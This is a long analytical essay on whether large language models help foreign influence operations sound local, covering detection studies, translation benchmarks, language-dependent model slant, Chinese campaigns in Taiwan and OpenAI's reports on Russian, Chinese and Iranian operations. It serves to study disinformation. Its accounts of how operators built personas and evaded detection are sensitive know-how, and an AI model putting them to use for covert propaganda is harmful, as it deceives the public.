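Earlier studies often found that people do no better than chance at telling machine-written text from human writing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Wang and colleagues tried to find the upper limit of this ability, using 16 collections of text in nine languages and nine fields. Their 19 annotators correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a text 87.6 per cent of the time.

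Human writers were more concrete than the models, varied more from one text to the next, and handled cultural nuance better, while grammar offered few clues to which texts were machine-written. Describing these differences to the models narrowed the gap in more than half of the cases but did not close it. The annotators did not always prefer the human text, especially when they could not tell which text that was.

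The charity experiment seems to contradict this, since its readers suspected an LLM about as often when a person had written the advertisement as when an LLM had. But those readers saw one short text and had no reason to study it. The nineteen annotators' results show what attentive readers can detect, but people scrolling through a forum are more like the charity readers.

Even a reader as good as the annotators would struggle on a real forum, because most comments there come from people. Suppose a share $q$ of the comments is machine-written and a reader judges any comment correctly with probability $a$. The chance that a comment the reader suspects really is machine-written is

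$$\frac{a\,q}{a\,q + (1-a)(1-q)}.$$

With $a = 0.876$ and one comment in 50 from a machine, machines would have written about 13 per cent of the comments that the reader suspected, and real people would have written the rest. The reader's suspicions are more likely to be right when the same account posts many times, which may be why users complained of bots in the channels where the Telegram network kept posting.

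A missing article or a misused idiom used to suggest that a writer was foreign. The lack of concreteness in machine-written text suggests only that the writer used a chatbot, as many native speakers do.

### African languages

Nearly all translations into Maasai, which people speak in Kenya and Tanzania, failed in the WMT contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 9.8 points out of 100, and the professional translation got 9.6. Systems often answered in Swahili, a much larger language. The professional translation's low score shows that something was also wrong with the test. The four annotators barely agreed with one another, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a Maasai reader would accept the text. Kocmi and colleagues still call the machine translations largely unusable.

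Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but annotators had to rewrite nearly all of the idiom dialogues that GPT-5 drafted in it. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 (where 1 is a perfect relationship) between a model's translation quality in a language and the logarithm of that language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. This means that each tenfold increase in a language's share goes with about the same gain in quality. English makes up about 41 per cent of the collection, and Fijian about 0.0001 per cent.

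The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model translates into a language, as Yoruba shows, and so is the label "low-resource". Gemini translated into Bhojpuri slightly better than the professionals did, although Bhojpuri has very little digital text compared with Hindi, its close relative.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, a commentary on military interpreters, is more pessimistic. It notes that even Swahili, with 200 million speakers, lacks enough training data, and concludes that AI beats people on speed and cost but never on quality. The WMT scores contradict that conclusion for Ukrainian, Serbian and Russian. Much of the commentary's evidence concerns older technology, including the translation devices that US forces carried in Iraq. It is probably still right about the smaller African languages.

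Weak output does not necessarily protect the people who speak these languages. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) analyse risks in Africa but do not test them. They note that the same shortage of text also hampers defences against disinformation. Automated moderation and fact-checking work badly in under-resourced languages too, so they may miss even a clumsy campaign. Operators can also avoid weak output by writing in English or French, mixing languages, or working with local people.

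An operator who writes in English or French would miss some readers, but perhaps not the most important ones. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used news source in 38 countries that pollsters surveyed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people who are online overlap heavily with the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who pass stories on. A story that begins in French on Facebook can reach a village in Bambara through a radio presenter, who supplies the local idiom.

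### Political slant that changes with the language

A model's politics also depend on the language in which people address it. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three recent models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten supported the Russian view and ten the Ukrainian one. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. The balance for a language is

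$$B = \bar{A}_{\text{Russian}} - \bar{A}_{\text{Ukrainian}},$$

the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a negative number means that the models leaned towards Ukraine.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

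The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but by very different amounts. Chupilkin matched the languages to the countries where they are official and found that countries whose languages produced a weaker lean towards Ukraine tended to have a more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies. One possible explanation is that each side's propaganda ends up in the models' training text, though the study did not trace any of it.

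Models' weaker ability in small languages may explain part of the pattern. A model that handles Sango poorly may give vaguer answers, which pull the balance towards zero. That would make the models look less pro-Ukrainian in small languages even without any propaganda. Weaker ability cannot explain the difference between Swedish and Mandarin, because the models handle both well.

If a model's default opinions in a language resemble those of its speakers, a persona that chats about the news will sound more typical of the country. But a Russian operator who wants pro-Russian comments in Latvian then has to override those defaults. Instructions can evidently do this, since DCWeekly's operators got the anti-Ukrainian articles they asked for. Slips are more likely in details the instructions don't cover, such as which of two names to use for a place, and a foreign operator may not notice them.

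Using a locally made model does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's free Gemma 3 model with three free models adapted from it, two for Ukrainian users and one, Saiga, for Russian users. They tested the models in English, Ukrainian and Russian on ten disputed claims about the war, such as the idea that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. When the questions were in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.

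Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the mix of training text and the form of the question mattered more than the community a model was meant for. The models were small, with 12 billion parameters, and forcing them to divide 100 per cent between two opposing positions is artificial. Even so, an operator who expects Russian views from a "Russian" model may not get them.

### New models and native editors

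Researchers found most of the weaknesses above in models that developers have since replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 researchers were testing GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.8. Burkert and colleagues found that the penalty for low-resource languages was shrinking with successive releases. Benchmark gains can exaggerate gains in ordinary use, but the WMT rankings rest on human judgment, and they moved from a clear human lead to a machine lead in most large languages within about three years.

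A faster remedy is to hire one native speaker to correct what the model writes. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) offers a hint that this can work well. An LLM ranked the entries in the 2026 contest. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft came first or second in every language pair in which they were entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, well behind strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5.

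The judge was an LLM, so it may favor text that began as machine output. It may also prefer a polished translation to a first draft, whoever wrote it. The researchers say only human judgments can settle which explanation is right. The 2025 contest gives some independent support for using a human editor. Kocmi and colleagues found that for most passages at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but no single system did so consistently, so a native reader can help by choosing the good ones.

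Whether an editor saves time depends mostly on $p$, the share of usable drafts in the 2023 cost calculation. A native reviewer will find most Serbian or Ukrainian text usable, so $p$ is close to 1 and one person can do the work of many. For the Yoruba and Emirati dialogues, $p$ was close to zero because annotators rewrote almost everything. The operator saves very little in such cases, since a native speaker still has to do the writing.

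Editors can also correct errors that translation scores don't measure. A Mexican editor would automatically change *factura* to *recibo*, and would notice a political remark that no Mexican would make. But an editor who understands the text may also understand its purpose, and is a potential witness, as Peace Data's freelancers were.

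## Taiwan: Chinese operations against an audience that shares the language

Mandarin is the main language on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, so a propagandist in Beijing can write to a voter in Taipei without a translator. Spamouflage's operators struggled with English, but they know Chinese. Taiwan therefore comes close to an experiment in which operators already have the first layer of cultural competence, correct language, and have to work only on idiom, local knowledge and a believable identity. If correct language had been the main thing foreign operators lacked, Chinese operators should have passed as Taiwanese long before LLMs appeared.

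Taiwanese investigators nevertheless caught many of them by their writing. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan uses traditional ones. Free software can convert between the two, but it makes mistakes because one simplified character sometimes stands for two traditional ones. For example, the simplified 发 can mean "send out" (發 in Taiwan) or "hair" (髮), and a careless conversion can choose the wrong character.

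Vocabulary also differs between China and Taiwan. Someone in Shanghai complaining about a video's poor quality would call the video 視頻 and its quality 質量. In Taiwan, a video is usually 影片 and quality is 品質, while 質量 means mass in physics. Perfectly converting the characters keeps the complaint grammatical, but to a Taiwanese reader it seems to be about the video's mass.

Taiwan's politics are harder for mainland writers to imitate than its vocabulary. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which governs Taiwan and rejects Beijing's claim to the island, leads the pan-green camp. Its main rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), favours closer relations with China, and the smaller Taiwan People's Party also opposes the DPP. A writer who knows these parties only from mainland newspapers will get their names right but their supporters' jokes and grudges wrong.

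### How operators have given themselves away

In November 2026, many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan were still mixing simplified characters into their posts, and most of them showed a location in mainland China or Hong Kong. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports these findings from an investigation by the BBC's fact-checking team and The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese outlet. Operators could have avoided the simplified characters with a converter that existed decades before ChatGPT. They seem to have lacked care more than ability, so a better model would not help unless they bothered to use it.

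Using an LLM can also cause a slip. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles to attract clicks, with a leftover instruction to rewrite the article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history. Jao considers the instruction stronger evidence of an interest in Taiwan than traditional characters alone, which people in Hong Kong also use. DCWeekly's network made the same kind of mistake in English and French.

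In another case, the written Chinese was fine. Taiwan held votes in July and August 2025 on whether to remove lawmakers friendly to China. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites. In 91 posts they used the same slogan, "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green", which uses the local term for the DPP's camp. But a Taiwanese woman writing for other Taiwanese people has little reason to state her nationality, especially in the same words as dozens of other accounts. An LLM could have given each account its own wording, but it would still have been odd for so many women on dating sites to discuss the same recall vote.

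The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) lists mainland phrases among the common signs of Chinese bots, along with simultaneous posts and artificially inflated view counts. Only the phrases involve language, and the list doesn't cover operators who went undetected.

Operators can also repeat what some Taiwanese people are already saying, which takes little insight into Taiwanese society. Lingua Sinica's *Chinese Propaganda Floods Taiwanese Social Media* reports a warning from IORG, a Taiwanese research group, that Chinese campaigns adopt the rhetoric of Taiwan's opposition parties, which makes them hard to tell from genuine domestic criticism. Some videos in the BBC's investigation revived a rumour that former president Tsai Ing-wen had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics. The university had refuted the claim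 in 2019. The Internet Research Agency similarly copied posts by real Americans.

### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that they regard as closely aligned with the government's interests. The documents seem to describe an attempt to use AI to make up for a lack of local knowledge. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the system collects information from social media profiles and uses generative AI, including an open-source reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to run personas that can tailor their messages to particular audiences and imitate real people. The researchers wrote that the content "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection".

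If such a system worked as described, it would help with the parts of cultural competence that a shared language does not provide. A persona modelled on Taiwanese users' posts could reproduce their vocabulary, complaints and sense of humour, even if its operators had never lived in Taiwan.

The documents reportedly show that GoLaxy used its personas before Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election and to counter opposition to the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. They also show that the company compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders, but Axios does not report that its personas ever addressed Americans.

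GoLaxy denied the claims. The researchers had not released the documents, and Axios could not independently verify them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a passage describes a finished system, a plan or a sales pitch, and companies tend to overstate what their products can do.

The documents also cannot show that Taiwanese voters in 2024 were talking to personas as capable as the ones GoLaxy later described. DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election, so whatever GoLaxy did in 2024 must have used older technology.

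Much of the AI material that people noticed in 2024 was not subtle. The DPP's list of examples, in 台灣好新聞's *中共把2026九合一選舉列為對台工作關鍵！ 民進黨曝AI介選「精準投放、身分偽裝」新招* (2026), includes a video "secret history" of Tsai, a probably faked recording of the businessman Terry Gou, and virtual news presenters. The party has an interest in presenting itself as Beijing's victim, but GoLaxy's supposed personas would be hard for either a party or a newspaper to notice.

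### Interviews in Taiwan and India

People watching Taiwan's internet during that election saw AI help outsiders in a more mundane way. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which is separate from the similarly titled DCWeekly study, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people for a total of 64 hours. The 35 in Taiwan, interviewed between December 2023 and January 2024, were "defenders": fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, officials and security specialists. The 37 in India, interviewed in June 2024 just after the national election, also included people who made political content, such as consultants, influencers and advertisers.

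Taiwanese defenders had long recognised foreign posts by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones. Daepp and colleagues say AI helps operators get past this defence. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs and the Taiwanese forum PTT, described noticing a different clue when accounts quarrelled in Chinese on PTT while quarrelling in English with people in the United States. Tu reasoned that real Taiwanese people could not have switched languages so quickly and so well.

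Good English made these accounts more suspicious. Each post may have been convincing by itself, but the person supposedly behind them was not. Good English is a weaker clue now that any Taiwanese person with a chatbot can argue fluently in it, and it never proved that the accounts were Chinese.

In India, the outsiders were often Indians from other parts of the country. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant from the north, hired local staff in other regions, who used ChatGPT to translate their languages into English. The result was "broken English, but at least it was legible", and Shrivastav felt able to work anywhere in India. Campaigns also used AI to dub politicians' speeches into other languages. The translations helped Shrivastav understand what local people were saying, but not write like one of them, and the local staff presumably supplied much of the cultural competence themselves.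 AI was also still limited in many of India's smaller languages, according to Daepp and colleagues.

Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of candidates, were a small part of what people saw, although nearly everyone had expected them to be the main problem. Indian creators mostly wanted to make a politician look good or ridiculous, which does not require fooling anyone. Shrivastav's team made one image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI-made, and thought the message got through anyway. An obvious fake also protected its maker from lawsuits and a ruined reputation.

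The Taiwanese defenders were more worried about what Daepp and colleagues call distortion, making some views seem more common than they are and drowning out others. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared it to hackers flooding a website with requests until nobody else can get in. After the translation of a government alert wrongly described a Chinese satellite launch as a missile, large numbers of AI-varied posts about it soon appeared. Such posts deceive readers about who is speaking and how many people agree, even if every statement in them is true. The finding that deception was not the main use is therefore about the messages' content more than the senders' identity.

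By this argument, foreign operators gain more from AI than local ones do, because the risks that restrain local creators hardly affect them. An Indian influencer who meets clients every day has a reputation to protect and can be arrested, while someone abroad with a disposable account has little to fear from scandal or the police. But an account without a reputation also has little influence, and even native-run operations can use accounts that lack credibility. One interviewee paid for supportive comments, then found that the same accounts had previously posted for the opposing party.

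The researchers did not interview anyone who made propaganda aimed at Taiwan. The Taiwanese half of the study records what defenders inferred, and the reasons people gave for choosing not to deceive come from Indians working in their own country. A Chinese operator may see the matter differently. However, ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election*, on the party's 2025 leadership contest, also reports that attempts to pass off a fake event as real were a fairly small part of the AI propaganda in Taiwan.

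### The local elections of November 2026

Taiwan elected its mayors, councillors and other local officials on 28 November 2026. By then, LLMs were far better than they had been during the interviews, and Taiwanese officials had spent months warning about them. *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026) reported that the National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, told lawmakers it had counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of the year, about 48 per cent more than before.

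This number is little help in estimating AI's share, because it covers disputed messages of every kind. It can also rise because an agency searches more thoroughly. The Bureau answers to a government whose ruling party is the main target, although accusations of foreign interference no longer come only from that side. ChinaTalk notes that Hau, a candidate in the KMT's 2025 leadership race, blamed "overseas" accounts for hostile posts after the party had spent years disputing such claims.

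A week before the November 28 elections, Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reported that the government had flagged nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta. The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) reported that the accounts were on Threads, a text-based platform popular in Taiwan, and that officials also alleged fake personas and 2,150 AI videos. Meta removed the accounts, but a platform can remove an account simply for being fake, so the removal does not establish that China ran all of them.

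Vanderbilt's researchers and Doublethink Lab analysed posts from October and November with a tool that compares patterns of language, tone and word choice to separate people from automated accounts. webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which summarises The New York Times' coverage of the research, describes a mixture of traditional, AI-driven and hybrid accounts. The hybrids, or "cyborgs", combined AI-generated pictures with human-written text.

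If that description is right, some operators used AI mainly for the parts of a persona that a mainland writer cannot type, such as a face and photos of daily life. This would make sense for operations against Taiwan, because people on the mainland can already write the text, so AI adds less to it than it would in Polish or English.

The campaign also showed considerable patience, according to Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt. Some accounts spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram and turned to politics on Threads only as the elections approached. Others began with food, animals and celebrities, as Barnes (2026) also reported in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*. Some pretended to support the DPP while their interactions amplified pro-China accounts. An account with months of history and real followers has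 a stronger identity than Julie's nine-day-old one, and it already has some of the audience it needs.

Both this research and the BBC's found accounts that posted during office hours, which suggests paid staff. The Internet Research Agency's posting hours also matched the working day in Moscow. Posting hours can't show whether these accounts were run from Taiwan or China, because the two share a time zone and a public relations firm in Taipei would keep the same hours as one in Beijing.

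Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026) reports that AI-generated material does not reveal who made it, so investigators have to study networks of accounts and their links to known actors. In earlier material, a simplified character or a mainland phrase at least indicated where the text came from.

The researchers found no evidence of the finely targeted messaging that GoLaxy's documents had described. In October, however, Taiwanese security officials named the company's system among the tools China was using to generate personas and tailor persuasion to individuals, according to 三立新聞網's *習近平伸手介選／中共AI滲透網路社群 養生帳號暗藏反轉「洗腦」危機*. The officials may have had intelligence that the researchers lacked, or they may have been repeating the leaked documents. Tailored messages are also hard to find from outside because each person sees only a few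 of them.

Shortly before the vote, security officials described content farms and Facebook pages that published columns falsely attributed to dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars, according to 三立新聞網's *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文*. A real scholar's name brings an established local reputation, but the scholar can object, a risk operators avoid by inventing personas.

The videos in the BBC's investigation were much less refined. One network had published more than 500 since May 2025, nearly all hostile to the DPP. Some were obviously fake, showing President Lai Ching-te in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes. Others made claims that viewers might believe, for example that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war. The most widely shared one put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and went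 to court. The videos drew tens of millions of views, more than half of them in the four months before the election.

Written posts also reached many people. After the election, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's finding that 100 suspected accounts had attracted more than 25 million views. This is an average of about 250,000 views per account, and slightly more than one view for every person in Taiwan. Most pro-Western accounts in *Unheard Voice* drew far less attention. But a few heavy users may account for many of the views, and Chinese networks are known to inflate view counts.

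It is even harder to say what effect the views had. Doublethink Lab surveyed Taiwanese people by telephone about their politics, beliefs and sources of information. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites the results as proof that people's politics and beliefs correlate with their sources, but concedes that it is difficult to show that Chinese campaigns changed anyone's mind. KMT supporters may simply prefer sources that agree with them, and Chinese operators seek out those supporters.

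Experts consulted for Chew's *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026) thought disinformation could damage trust in democracy without directly changing votes. Suspicion had become a weapon in domestic politics. In mid-October, a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people who supported Shen online were paid propagandists. A shared language makes this accusation easy to make, because genuine citizens can't disprove it by how they speak or write.

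Taiwanese Hokkien would be harder for Chinese operators than Mandarin. It is the family language of many Taiwanese people, especially older ones and those in the south, and candidates use it at rallies to sound like part of the crowd. Most speakers seldom write it, so models have little text to learn from, and LLMs are still unreliable in other small dialects. There seems to be no public report of Chinese operators using AI-generated Hokkien speech in the 2026 campaign, though they produced hundreds of videos.

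Chinese operators may not have needed Hokkien, since nearly all Taiwanese voters understand Mandarin and Threads is mostly text. They could also hire people from southern Fujian, where Hokkien comes from. But Taiwanese Hokkien has its own accent and many words from the Japanese colonial period, including the one for a motorcycle, so a speaker from Fujian might still not sound local.

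## English-language audiences: from "Bad Grammar" in 2024 to "Bogus Bylines" in 2026

Chinese operators already knew Taiwan's main language, but most operators targeting Americans or Britons have to write in a second language. LLMs also write best in English, so if they have closed the gap anywhere, they should have closed it here. Since 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published reports on the influence operations it catches among its users. These reports make it possible to follow operations aimed at English readers as the models improved.

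OpenAI has evidence that nobody else has. Facebook can see what an operator posts, but OpenAI can also see what the operator asked its models for, in which language, and sometimes what the operator told a boss about the results. It can't see operators who use other companies' models or run free ones on their own computers. It also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches abusers and that its product has done them little good.

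### Translators and proofreaders in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to five operations in the previous three months. One was a previously unknown Russian network that posted comments on Telegram about politics in the United States and Moldova, mostly to weaken support for Ukraine. Its operators used ChatGPT to write comments and to fix the program that posted them. OpenAI named the network "Bad Grammar" for its faulty English.

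"Bad Grammar" is an odd name for an operation that used ChatGPT, because even the models of 2024 rarely made grammatical mistakes in English. The operators probably didn't use it for everything, and the Russian speakers among them made their usual mistakes when they wrote comments without it. Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's principal investigator, said in NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* that the five operations had mixed machine-written and human-written material.

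Two of the other operations were older ones that had started using OpenAI's tools. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news outlets, used ChatGPT to translate articles from Russian into English and French and to turn articles into Facebook posts. Spamouflage, whose English videos had contained language errors in 2020, now generated posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). Both operations would otherwise have needed translators for this work.

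OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Some Spamouflage posts drew replies only from other accounts in the network, and some of the few real people who responded to the five operations called the posts fake. Nimmo told NPR that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". AI had given them more material and better translations, but they lacked a credible way to reach people.

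One of the five operations, run by the Tel Aviv political marketing firm Stoic, is a rough check on Nimmo's point. Its fake accounts posed as Jewish students and African Americans and posted about the war in Gaza. Stoic's staff probably had less trouble with English than a Russian troll farm did, yet OpenAI found no significant traction for Stoic either.

Still, good writing can gain distribution if it persuades someone with an audience to publish it. None of the five operations seems to have tried this seriously.

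### Long dashes and electricity bills

By October 2025 the English had changed. Chatbots use em dashes, the long dashes that can replace commas or brackets, so often that many readers take them as a sign of machine writing. OpenAI found them in a Chinese operation's posts arguing about the South China Sea, most of which China claims with a "nine-dash line" on its maps, so it called the operation "Nine-emdash Line".

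According to OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), the English posts mostly accused Vietnam of harming the environment in the South China Sea or criticised the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, often accusing him of using drugs. A smaller number of English posts concerned American politics, and posts in Cantonese attacked Hong Kong's democracy activists.

In less than a year and a half, the operators' English had gone from too foreign to too polished. But an em dash is much weaker evidence of a foreign author than a missing "a" or "the", because many Filipinos and Americans use chatbots too, and novelists used the dash long before chatbots existed.

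The operation had bigger problems than the dashes. The accounts used stock photographs or the platform's default usernames, and they reposted hashtags and videos from earlier Chinese operations. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently noticed some of the accounts because they posted so persistently. In one exchange, an operator attacked Hong Kong activists from one account and then praised them from another, and nobody outside the network joined in. OpenAI rated the operation a two on the Breakout Scale.

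The operators had also asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people posting under #MyImmigrantStory, a hashtag that had been in wide use for years. The model recommended music and pictures, and OpenAI found the resulting post on TikTok, but the advice did not bring it an audience. OpenAI judged that for research, such as finding small forums or common Tibetan names, ChatGPT gave the operators "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability", because a search engine returned similar results.

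Like the imaginary Spanish speaker whose electricity bill had doubled, the fake personas in a later Chinese operation complained about rising bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group it calls "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese and got back English comments in which supposed Americans complained that AI data centres were driving up household bills.

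The grievance was real. The operators took material about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks, from a genuine regional newspaper. Posts on X linked to real news stories on the subject. This was a sensible way to make up for having no first-hand experience of American electricity bills, and DCWeekly's operators had done something similar with Fox News.

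They were less careful with their hashtags, which included #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess. The English in the comments may have been faultless, but somebody who is furious about a bill is unlikely to have heard of a capacity auction, and even less likely to tag a complaint with #datacentersuccess, which suits the other side of the argument.

Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. The operators seem to have known what was missing. In an internal document about Facebook, they planned to build trustworthy personas with daily lives and to mix ordinary posts with advertisements. The accounts that began by posting about food and animals before Taiwan's elections followed much the same plan.

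They used more plausible personas with a different audience. Some were Chinese immigrants in the United States, such as students, mothers and clerks, who encouraged a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to talk about American policy failures. A Chinese operator has to invent much less to play a Chinese immigrant than to play a retired nurse from Barnsley, and slightly foreign English would suit an immigrant.

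In the same document, OpenAI described a second group, "Tech and Tariffs", which asked for short, colloquial comments and for cartoons about American trade policy. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A model can supply the colloquial tone, but it cannot remove the limits employers set on what operators may draw. OpenAI placed this activity in category one.

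OpenAI has a stake in this matter because it depends on data centres and believes that accounts connected to Tech and Tariffs spread false stories about ChatGPT users' data. However, it acknowledged that Americans' concerns about energy prices were sincere and found no sign that either group had changed public opinion.

### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian-run operation much more elaborate than a set of fake commenters. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, and published research papers and an index of countries' sovereignty that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the institute on social media, mostly in English. They asked the model to hide any linguistic sign that they were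 Russian. This might have fooled readers, but OpenAI could see that they were working in Russian.

Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, wrote in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI had let the operators promote the institute "without the language mistakes that previously gave campaigns away". This is fair for the posts that ChatGPT wrote, but the rest of the operation was full of such mistakes.

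One article on the institute's website mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". Somebody had apparently written the article in Russian or a related language and run it through a translation program, which transliterated the word as if it were a name. A good LLM would almost certainly have translated it correctly, and OpenAI found that its models had not produced the website's articles.

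A Telegram channel called American Observer, which posed as an American news outlet, had a biography promising "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". It is unclear what "hazzy" was meant to be. One of the ChatGPT users had the model draw the channel's profile picture and repeatedly asked it to summarise the channel's activity in Russian, but apparently nobody asked it to check the biography. An LLM corrects only the text that people give it, which also seems to be why Taiwanese investigators were still finding simplified characters.

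The institute got around the language problem by stealing most of its research. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The English was excellent because real scholars had written it, but the operators sometimes credited the work to the wrong person, as when they put the name of an Australian professor of food science on a paper about migration.

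The list of experts was also careless. Fortune (2026) found that it included scholars who had died before the institute existed, and a living one who first heard of the site from Fortune's reporter. At least three of the people listed were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and none of them knew of the institute. The institute insisted that it was legitimate. Better English would not have helped, because a reader can notice a dead contributor without any feel for the language.

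OpenAI put the operation at the low end of category three. The polished promotional posts mostly had few views. The Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though some of those followers may not have been real people. At least one channel had the worst English in the operation. Brandt concluded that AI was accelerating foreign operations but not quite revolutionising them.

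### Iran's invented journalists

An Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" put fluent English to better use than an earlier Iranian group had, by offering its articles to editors at publications that already had readers. OpenAI described the operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes the earlier group, which also used ChatGPT to write articles in English. Its articles covered the American and British elections, and it published them on five websites and had fake accounts post comments.

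The operators used seven invented names, among them Ervin B. Hoskins, Sophia Gonzalez and Michael Harrison, with biographies that mostly placed them in the United States. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators wrote their instructions in Persian, and ChatGPT checked and revised the articles and wrote the covering letters to editors. The invented journalists also had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks.

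OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. They covered world politics, the Middle East and the conflict between Iran and the United States. The operation became more active after war broke out between the two countries in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Editors were presumably looking for opinions on the war. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) mentions a small Florida newspaper that ran a column in which Hoskins warned Americans about the war's consequences.

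Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The site has since taken down the authors' pages.

Darren Linvill, who had helped trace DCWeekly, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said such an operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. By contrast, he described the Russians behind "Dark Clark", a campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed on the same day, as underlings looking for a shortcut that helped get them caught.

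There are good reasons to agree about the Iranians. The readers in Goldstein's experiment, who found foreign propaganda persuasive despite its mistakes, had been paid to read it, but an editor can reject a submission after one clumsy paragraph. Correct English may therefore matter more for getting past an editor than for persuading the public. Correspondence with editors matters too. An odd reply to an editor helped expose the Inside Syria Media Center, and ChatGPT makes it easy to write a normal one.

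The articles were also undemanding for the operators in other respects. Geopolitical columns are formal and cover subjects found in newspapers everywhere, so the writer needs no dialect, jokes or opinions on local matters such as the hospital. A freelancer whom the editor has never met can get by with a name, a face and a short biography. Hoskins would have had a much harder time in the comments section of that Florida newspaper, where other readers might have asked which part of the county the family came from.

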